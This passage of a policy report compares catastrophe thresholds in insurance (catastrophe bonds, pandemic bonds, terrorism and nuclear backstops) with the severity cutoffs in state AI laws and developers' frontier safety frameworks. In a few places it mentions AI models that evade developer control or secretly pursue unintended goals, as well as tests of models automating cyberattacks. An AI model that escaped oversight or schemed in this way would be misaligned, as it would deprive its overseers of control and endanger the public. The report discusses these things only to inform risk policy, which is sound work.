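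The threshold is much higher in some other places, at $500 million in Latin America and $2 billion in Japan. In 2022 Verisk was looking for ways to lower its thresholds in Asia, so the differences probably reflect how hard the data are to collect, not a belief that Japan can easily absorb a billion-dollar loss. PCS has also lowered its threshold to match a legal one. Claims Journal (2005) reported that in 2005 PCS began numbering American terrorist attacks at $5 million, a fifth of its usual threshold, to match the federal law on terrorism insurance.

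PCS leaves out uninsured property, and deaths do not count towards its thresholds. Its worldwide terrorism service lists attacks that cause at least $25 million in insured losses. It did not list the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed more than 250 people, because the insured loss was too small.

### Three ways to trigger a catastrophe bond

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against years with very large claims. They can also buy this protection from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up, say, $100 million, which a separate company holds in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a premium on top of the interest. If a specified catastrophe happens, the insurer receives some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q2 2026* (2026) puts the amount outstanding at $65.6 billion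 at the end of June 2026.

The contract has to specify exactly when investors lose their money, and there are three main ways to do it.

| Trigger | What it measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The insurer's own losses | The payment matches the loss | Payment is slow, and the insurer affects the size of the claim |
| Industry index | The whole industry's losses, as PCS or a similar body estimates them | Investors don't have to examine one insurer's books | The insurer may do much worse than the industry |
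| Parametric | A physical measurement, such as a storm's air pressure | Payment is fast and hard to manipulate | The measurement may not match the damage |

Suppose a bond pays when a hurricane costs the insurance industry more than $10 billion. An insurer whose customers mostly live in one flattened town could lose $300 million in an $8 billion storm and receive nothing. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk.

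A parametric trigger can also fail to pay after a damaging event. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, by the actuary Xuan You, compares two hurricanes that struck Jamaica while the country had a $150 million bond triggered by air pressure. Beryl did significant damage in 2024, but its pressure did not meet the threshold, so the bond paid nothing. Melissa, the most powerful storm ever to make landfall there, hit in October 2025, and Jamaica had the full $150 million by December.

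An indemnity trigger avoids most of this mismatch, but it gives the insurer less reason to be careful. If a bond covers every dollar of claims above $500 million, an insurer that has already paid $500 million gains little by disputing a doubtful claim. Investors seem willing to accept this. By value, almost 78% of the catastrophe bonds issued in 2026 up to August had an indemnity trigger, the highest share on record, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026).

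Speed is the main reason to choose a parametric trigger anyway. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) say in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that parametric schemes can pay within days or weeks, while schemes that require proof of loss typically take months or even years.

### The pandemic bonds that paid late

The World Bank's pandemic bonds used parametric triggers, but these did not release money quickly. After donors responded slowly to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the bank set up a fund to get money quickly to the poorest countries in an outbreak. In 2017 it bought up to $425 million of cover for the fund from investors and insurers, and donor countries paid the premiums.

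World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists what had to happen before the insurance paid for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases, with laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of them
- at least 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the World Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in cases in the borrowing countries

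The 12-week rule alone made an early payment impossible. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* reported that the World Bank dated the start of COVID-19 to December 31, 2019, so the bond could not pay out before March 24, 2020. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks.

The growth test, which compared one week's cases with the next week's, then added more delay. On April 14 Euromoney was still reporting that the outbreak had failed the test. A few days later the firm that did the calculations used data up to April 13 to confirm that COVID-19 had met every condition. By then 11 weeks had passed since the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The bank divided the money among 64 countries on April 27 and finished transferring it on September 30.

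The payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the total cover. The bank had bought two classes of insurance. The $150 million class paid in full, but the $275 million class was mainly for influenza and released only 16.67% of its value for a coronavirus:

$150 million + (0.1667 × $275 million) = $195.84 million

The same insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people. The bank had designed it for epidemics that spread across borders, and this one stayed in a single country apart from four deaths in Uganda. A separate cash fund, which had no rigid trigger, paid $50 million. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the whole facility "an embarrassing mistake", as *The devil's in the detail* recounts.

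In purely financial terms, the bonds were a decent bargain, since donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out nearly twice that. The World Bank notes that when COVID-19 met the conditions, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases, though these countries could do little testing. Madhav and colleagues say that no financing scheme of the time could have covered the cost of COVID-19.

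The underlying problem was that the trigger did not suit its purpose. Money for containing an outbreak is most useful in the first weeks, when nobody can prove that the outbreak will become a disaster, but investors wanted proof before they gave up their capital. Madhav and colleagues think the growth test probably came from this conflict, because passing it was evidence that the outbreak was still getting worse and the money was still needed. Each extra condition protects investors from paying for a false alarm but makes it more likely that a real disaster brings no payout. Anyone who writes a trigger for AI harm will face the same trade-off if the harm can spread quickly, as an engineered virus or self-copying malicious software can.

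### A five-step scale for cyberattacks

Parametric triggers are easiest to write for storms and earthquakes because instruments measure their intensity. Cyberattacks have no equivalent of wind speed, so insurers have to define a cyber catastrophe by the losses it causes. PCS requires insured losses of at least $250 million from a common cause, affecting more than one insurer and more than one insured party.

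Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that the insurance industry helped create, counts uninsured losses as well. It rates attacks from 1 to 5, much as meteorologists rate hurricanes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, analysts add up costs such as lost business, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers, and estimate how many people or organisations the attack affected. These two figures determine the rating.

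In August 2025 a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for weeks. The Centre estimated the damage to the British economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and found that the attack disrupted more than 5,000 organisations. It was the costliest cyber event in the country's history, but the Centre put it only in Category 3. The Centre put an attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer earlier that year in Category 2, according to TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history*.

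Wells (2025) gives the Centre's estimate as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, with a warning that the true figure could be higher if the attack had seriously damaged the systems that run the factories. The whole range falls within Category 3, which covers losses from £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). If the Centre had used a single cutoff at £2 billion, it could not have determined from this estimate whether the attack crossed it. Wide bands let people classify a disaster before they know its exact cost, which is a good reason to use several of them for AI incidents too.

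### The American terrorism backstop, layer by layer

The September 2001 attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money. Insurers had usually covered terrorism at no extra charge, but after the attacks they pulled back from offering it. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002 to restore coverage, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) explains. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage to businesses, and in return the government promises to share very large losses without charging a premium in advance.

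The law uses five figures.

| Layer | Figure | What it applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | More than $5 million | Insured losses from one attack | The Treasury Secretary may certify the attack as terrorism |
| Trigger | More than $200 million | The whole industry's losses from certified attacks in a year | Federal payments can begin |
| Deductible | 20% of premiums | Each insurer's relevant premiums in the previous year | The insurer pays this much alone |
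| Federal share | 80% | Each insurer's losses above its deductible | The Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
| Cap | $100 billion | The whole industry's losses in a year | Neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above it |

Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in relevant premiums last year and loses $700 million in a certified attack. That loss alone passes the $200 million trigger.

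Deductible: 20% × $1 billion = $200 million

Loss above the deductible: $700 million − $200 million = $500 million

Federal payment: 80% × $500 million = $400 million

Insurer's cost: $200 million + (20% × $500 million) = $300 million

The deductible rises with an insurer's premiums, so a small insurer can receive federal help after an attack that leaves a large one without any. An insurer with $5 billion in premiums has a $1 billion deductible and would bear all of a $700 million loss.

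The $200 million trigger, by contrast, depends on the whole industry's losses. Suppose a small insurer with $50 million in premiums loses $30 million. It bears the full $30 million if the industry's losses for the year total $190 million, but only $14 million if they total $210 million, even if the additional $20 million was lost by unrelated companies.

Most of the federal money works like a loan, because after an attack the Treasury must recover some or all of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. If the insurer in the first example were the only one with losses, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of its $400 million payment, or $560 million. Full recovery applies as long as the year's insured losses stay below a limit, about $53.3 billion in 2025. Taxpayers may bear a lasting cost only after an attack on roughly the scale of September 2001. The Treasury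 has never certified an attack or made a payment.

Besides the dollar thresholds, the law (reprinted in the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026)) requires a violent or dangerous act by someone trying to coerce the public or influence the government. An accident with an AI system would not qualify, however much it cost. Many cyberattacks might not either. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, doubted that they would meet the tests for violence, motive and location. A terrorist attack with a biological weapon made using AI would meet the definition, but businesses might still go unpaid because the backstop only reimburses losses that private policies cover. The Congressional Research Service warns that many of these policies may effectively exclude nuclear,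 chemical and biological attacks.

### The 2026 renewal bills

The program expires at the end of 2027, and both chambers of Congress have voted to extend it to the end of 2034. The House passed its bill 373 to 15 in June 2026, and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent in September. *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, a page from the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby group, says the chambers still had to reconcile the two bills and might do so in a larger one, such as the annual defence act.

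The Senate version would not change the program's structure. The House version would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029. It would also give the Treasury 90 days to certify an attack after announcing that it was considering doing so. The original House bill set the minimum at $25 million, but the committee cut this to $10 million. The committee wanted the backstop to apply "only to truly noteworthy events".

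Doubling the minimum would roughly make up for inflation since 2002. It would have little effect on federal spending because the government pays nothing until losses pass $200 million. The minimum matters more to businesses that declined terrorism cover, since their policies may exclude attacks that the Treasury certifies.

Representative John Rose proposed a bigger change: raising the trigger to $250 million, cutting the federal share to 70% and studying an annual fee for insurers. The committee rejected it by 49 votes to 2.

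### Pool Re and the nuclear scheme

Britain faced the same problem a decade earlier. After the Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London in 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain. In 1993, insurers and the government created Pool Re, a reinsurer that its member insurers own. Members pay it annual premiums. After an attack, each member pays up to a fixed amount and Pool Re pays the rest from its reserves, which have grown to billions of pounds. If the reserves ran out, the British Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. The British Treasury also has to certify an attack, but there is no minimum loss.

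The American nuclear industry has a backstop against accidents, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It has three tiers:

- **The operator's insurance.** The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance.
- **The other operators.** If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
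- **Congress.** The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides whether and how to compensate the remaining victims.

The Act has special rules for victims of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which is defined by injuries as well as money. Operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. To qualify, an accident must release a substantial amount of radiation beyond the site and do substantial harm there, either the death or hospitalisation of five people within 30 days or $5 million in damage. An accident that killed many people but destroyed very little would meet this harm threshold but not the terrorism law's.

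| | American terrorism scheme | Pool Re | Price-Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | The insurer, up to its deductible | The insurer, up to a fixed amount | The operator's private insurance |
| Pays next | The Treasury and the insurer, 80 to 20 | Pool Re's reserves | All reactor operators |
| When that runs out | Nobody has to pay losses above $100 billion | The British Treasury lends without a limit | Congress decides |
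| Charge in advance for the backstop | None | Yes | None |

The second tier of Price-Anderson gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. A company that runs ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The insurance scheme was only part of the reason, since they had other strong motives, including fear of tighter regulation.

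### The case for insuring AI catastrophes

Advocates of AI insurance care more about how insurers treat their customers than about compensation. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse the worst risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies would adopt better governance and safety technology to get lower premiums. Those methods would then become industry standards, and more companies would be willing to use AI.

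Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang make a similar case in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) for standards that set out what a safe developer does, audits that check it and insurance that puts a price on the risk. They think this could move faster than regulation and have more force than voluntary promises. They founded a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a financial stake in the idea, but it does have precedents. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, and carmakers redesign their cars to score well.

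Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) bases its proposal for AI on nuclear power. Trout would hold developers of the most advanced models liable for a "critical AI occurrence" without proof of negligence, cap their liability, and require them to insure against it. A critical occurrence is an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Including near misses goes further than the terrorism law and PCS, which cover only events that have caused financial losses. A near miss may be the best warning of a disaster that an insurer gets, even though it causes no loss.

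Another proposal is a mutual insurer that AI developers would own jointly, as American nuclear utilities own the mutual that insures their plants. Its members understand the technology better than any outside insurer, and each would lose money if another was careless. But few companies would share the losses. Price-Anderson spreads the cost of an accident over about 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If six of them each pledged $5 billion, the mutual would have $30 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions at which OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts. The members might also have losses at the same time, since a flaw in a widely used training method could affect all of their models.

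### Moral hazard, exclusions and capacity

An old objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. A free government backstop can make this worse. Above its deductible, an insurer in the American terrorism scheme pays 20 cents of each further dollar of losses, so it has less reason to insist on precautions. Hermann notes that GAO therefore recommended that any federal scheme to insure against cyberterrorism require or reward better security.

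This objection is weaker for AI developers because they already have a version of the problem without insurance. A company worth $20 billion that does $200 billion of damage can lose only $20 billion, so the other $180 billion gives it no financial reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would at least add an outside company with money at stake and a right to inspect. A free government guarantee would add no such inspector, and developers might reasonably read it as permission to take larger risks.

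A more immediate problem is that insurers appear ready to exclude some or all activities that involve AI from business liability policies at the next renewal, according to CSIS, although most policies are assumed to cover them now. EconoFact, a website where economists explain policy questions, gives a lack of reliable data on AI incidents as one reason. Advocates could answer that terrorism looked equally uninsurable in 2002, and that a law requiring insurers to offer cover, with a government backstop, brought the market back. But more than 20 years later, the Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether terrorism cover would stay available and affordable without government support.

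Possible losses may also exceed the insurance available. The news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of at most $300 million for new AI risks, though that figure was disputed. This is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage at which California's and New York's AI laws apply. Even an ordinary lawsuit can exceed a developer's cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company had made uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses.

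Anthropic warned investors of this risk when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover one. Companies list risks broadly in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. But the size of the catastrophe bond market supports the concern about capacity. A $200 billion loss would be three times the value of all the catastrophe bonds outstanding in June 2026, and that money is already committed to hurricanes, earthquakes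 and other disasters.

Private insurance therefore looks most useful for AI harms costing between millions and perhaps a few billion dollars, where insurers can pay and have a reason to demand precautions. Above that, only a government could promise to pay, and after a large enough disaster even that promise might be worthless. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the government charge developers for its guarantee before anything goes wrong, with higher fees for those who create more risk. It would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, and use the money to help fund safety research. This would reduce the moral hazard of a free backstop, but the fees would depend on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

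## The severity cutoffs that AI developers and laws use now

Three American states have set the same severity cutoff for AI at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. AI developers use different cutoffs or give no figure. The company entries below come from the frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed in December 2025.

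| Who set the line | Deaths or injuries | Money | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident, involving certain behaviour by the model |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Same | Same | Virtually the same |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damage | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
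| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition |
| Meta | No figure | No figure | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | No figure | "Severe harm", undefined |

### What the state laws cover

California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on this scale. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

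- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts without oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

If a model helps terrorists make a nerve gas that kills 60 people, the harm meets the cutoff. Sixty patient deaths from an attack on a hospital network probably wouldn't meet it if a hacker directed the model step by step, because a human was supervising the model.

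A serious injury counts as much as a death, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody also meets the threshold. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, so a cyberattack that did $200 million of damage and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion would not meet the property damage threshold.

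New York's definition is identical to California's, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Late amendments removed a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for Illinois's law and calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text has the same two figures.

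California requires any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk.

California uses the figure of 50 to determine which risks a company has to plan for, but its threshold for reporting accidents is much lower. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person is hurt as a result, the developer must tell the state, normally within 15 days.

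The state's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover. That review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures will stay at 50 people and $1 billion unless legislators change them. Inflation will slowly reduce the real value of the $1 billion, as it has for the $5 million minimum in the American terrorism insurance law since 2002.

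The European Union's AI Act relies by default on its compute threshold, though regulators can consider other measures, such as whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. None of these figures specifies an amount of harm. Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria.

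### How 100 became 50

In early July 2025, SB 53 set the cutoff at more than 100 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives that figure, then lists amendments that replace "100" with "50" and leave the $1 billion figure unchanged. The committee included the change among "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" and gave no reason for it, although halving the number brings more risks under the law.

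The committee did defend setting a high threshold, writing that it "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". It wrote this about a threshold of 100, but the argument would support 50 or 200 equally well.

Neither the committee nor the legislature appears to have published a reason for choosing either number, and there is none in the findings at the start of the enacted law. HSE's criterion also uses 50 deaths, but the committee didn't mention HSE when it discussed the definition, so the match may be a coincidence.

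Other drafters, including xAI, had also chosen 100. One bill before the Illinois General Assembly applied to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, and another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set its threshold at 100 or more. Illinois then enacted a law with California's figure of 50. The near-identical wording of the three states' laws suggests that they copied one another. This gives developers a single definition to work to, but it also makes the states' agreement weak evidence that 50 is the right number.

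The lower number widened the law, but most of the later changes narrowed it. According to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. In July the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September only a single incident counted. The July version also covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the enacted law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a model helped a human hacker carry out an attack that killed 150 people, the harm would have counted in July, when the threshold was 100, but it probably wouldn't now.

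The July amendments would also have required developers to tell the state the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own capability thresholds, but the enacted law does not include that requirement.

Opponents still thought the definition was too broad. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress called it "vague and overreaching" and said it lacked "clear and objective thresholds", according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote. The figures for deaths and damage are quite clear, but the complaint is reasonable about likelihood, because the law does not specify how probable a harm must be to count as "foreseeable and material".

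### What the companies commit to

If "thousands" and "hundreds" mean at least two of each, OpenAI's threshold starts at 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, which is 40 times the number of people in the state laws and 200 times the amount of money. A biological attack that killed 500 people with expert help from a model would be catastrophic under all three laws and exceed xAI's threshold, but it would not be severe harm by OpenAI's definition. In California, OpenAI therefore can't rely on its own definition to decide which risks its framework must address.

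xAI's figure applies only to misuse. The company set no limit for harm from a model that escapes human control, although California's law covers that case.

None of these cutoffs includes a probability, and in practice developers use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared three leading companies' thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Company and date of framework | When the cyber threshold is crossed | What it measures |
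|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Extra harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
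| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | The model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help | What the model can do |

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy said that advanced hacking ability could pose serious risks but that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". The February 2026 version dropped the category without setting a threshold. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, but the policy doesn't commit the company to adding safeguards if a model does well.

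Google DeepMind and OpenAI can classify the same model differently. Suppose a new model can automate an entire cyberattack on a typical company, but criminals already have other tools that work nearly as well. The model crosses OpenAI's High threshold because of what it can do, but it may not cross Google DeepMind's because it adds little to the harm criminals would cause anyway.

### The case for acting on capabilities

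A developer has to decide on safeguards before it releases a model. At that point it can measure what the model can do, but not how many criminals will misuse it or how often they will succeed. Anterola and colleagues describe a test in which a model tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The developer can run this test before release and repeat it on the next model to see how much has changed.

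Other people can repeat such tests. In July 2025, the California committee proposed that developers publish their capability thresholds so that outside experts could check the developers' reports. It would be much harder for the experts to check a claim that a model has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Capability thresholds can also give a warning before anyone is hurt. The committee cited Google's report that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. It then defined that level as cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

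The lack of data is another reason for laws not to require a probability. Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate a common numerical threshold for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support one. If a law required a probability anyway, developers might invent one.

A high severity cutoff complements this approach by keeping the number of risks manageable. If AI laws used the US military's standard, which counts one death as catastrophic, a developer would have to consider every way a chatbot might contribute to a death. With a cutoff of 50 deaths in one incident, the developer can focus on a few dangers, such as weapons and large cyberattacks, and test for those thoroughly.

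Aviation's software levels are also a good precedent for capability thresholds. Aviation uses these levels in place of a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate, and capability thresholds similarly replace a quantity that nobody can measure with one that developers can check.

This is a strong case for using capability tests, but it doesn't justify leaving out likelihood entirely. Under the aviation scheme, the developer has to meet objectives in a published standard, whereas AI developers write their own thresholds and choose what to do when a model crosses them. A threshold could be easy to test and still be far too high, and without a stated limit on risk, outsiders have nothing to compare it with.

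Many thresholds are not easy to test either. Companies tend to use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold became harder to test in 2025, when the company replaced the tenfold cut in cost with "severe scale". One of OpenAI's thresholds is fairly precise, though. A model crosses it if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

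### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed criticism of the companies' approach. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

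The paper found no company that stated its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, as both a severity and a probability. On this criterion, it gave OpenAI and Magic 10% each for putting rough numbers on severe harm, and Meta 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on measuring risk.

The table shows each company's overall score for setting a tolerance, including whether it described one in words. The last column also covers how well the company turned its tolerance into thresholds and limits on what it would do.

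| Company | Setting a risk tolerance | Risk analysis and evaluation as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 28% |
| xAI | 13% | 21% |
| Anthropic | Under 10% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Under 10% | 21% |
| Median of all 12 companies | Under 10% | 17% |

Meta ranked first on tolerance without giving a number of deaths, mainly because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent for each type of risk. That description scored 75%, compared with 50% for xAI's figures. A specific description can be more useful than a number because engineers can work backwards from an outcome such as "widespread fraud" to the abilities a model would need.

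Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. None showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance once a model crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind scored highest on this, at 50%, because it explained why particular abilities needed particular levels of security. Six companies scored 10% or less.

The scores reflect what companies had written, not what they did, and the assessors acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment. A low score therefore partly measures how far a company disagrees with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. Companies could also object that they lose marks for not stating probabilities that nobody can estimate.

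A company can state a risk limit before it can prove that it meets it, which weakens that objection. Suppose a developer says it will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Its estimates might be poor, but outsiders could ask how it chose its capability thresholds to meet that limit. They would also notice if it later changed the limit to 1 in 1,000. A developer without a stated limit still accepts some risk through its choice of safeguards, and it can accept more without telling anyone.

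The frameworks made such a change easy because they let OpenAI and Anthropic judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Each company could follow this reasoning correctly while the total risk kept rising.

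### A safety case that doesn't define severe harm

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

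Another Google DeepMind paper describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Human extinction qualifies, but a fatal crash by a self-driving car does not, because fatal crashes happen regularly. Google DeepMind says society, not the company, should decide where the line falls between these extremes.

This modesty has some merit, since critics such as Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies deciding how much risk the public should bear. But a company can leave that decision to society and still say which harms its own safety case covers. Without a definition, a reader can't tell whether Google DeepMind was ruling out a $3 billion cyberattack or only something hundreds of times worse. The reviewers likewise said the company was responsible for making the scale clear.

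The reviewers had to write their own definition before they could continue. They started from the figures in New York's RAISE Act and a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, a government body that advises on security. The British scale's "severe" level covers incidents that kill 101 to 1,000 people, cause thousands of casualties or do billions of pounds of economic damage. The reviewers settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Their figure for deaths is twice the RAISE Act's, and Google DeepMind's engineers may have had a different one in mind when they wrote the safety case.

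## Whether the probability of AI harm can be estimated well enough to use

Unlike aviation authorities and HSE, AI legislators and developers attach no probability to their severity thresholds. Whether they should depends on how accurate the estimates can be and how people would use them. HSE can use accident frequencies that may be wrong by a factor of ten because it also applies other tests. Banning every AI model with more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would require much better estimates than deciding whether hacking or biological weapons deserve more attention.

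### Why AI harm is hard to estimate

The engineers who assessed the fuel depot could start from past records of leaking tanks. AI has little accident history, so Koessler and colleagues expect estimates to rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse the models and which targets are vulnerable.

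Analysts also can't assign a probability to a disaster they haven't thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central weakness of current AI risk analysis. People tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which is a poor guide to a new technology.

Attackers also adapt. Criminals look for new targets when banks improve their defences, whereas a pump doesn't change its behaviour when engineers install a backup. More people may also turn to crime if it gets easier. If AI doubled the success rate of some attack and this attracted twice as many attackers, the harm would quadruple, but an analyst who assumed a fixed number of attackers would predict that it would only double.

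The models themselves change within months. Anterola and colleagues list results for the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The two models from February 2026 on their list never completed it in ten attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it six times out of ten. In an earlier evaluation, the same model completed it three times out of ten, so even a current model's success rate is hard to estimate.

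Finally, a company that needs a low risk estimate has an incentive to find one. If the true risk could be anywhere within a factor of ten, the company can choose the bottom of the range without telling an obvious lie. Koessler and colleagues warn that this would give its preferred result "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest bringing in outsiders and asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that nobody controls the overall estimate.

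Raman and colleagues doubt that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes can provide a clear line, and expect a very broad range instead. If experts put a yearly risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, they can't say whether it meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. With a range that wide, however, the choice of margin would decide whether a regulator approved the model, because the pessimistic end of the range is above the limit and the optimistic end is below it.

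### What a limit without a probability leaves out

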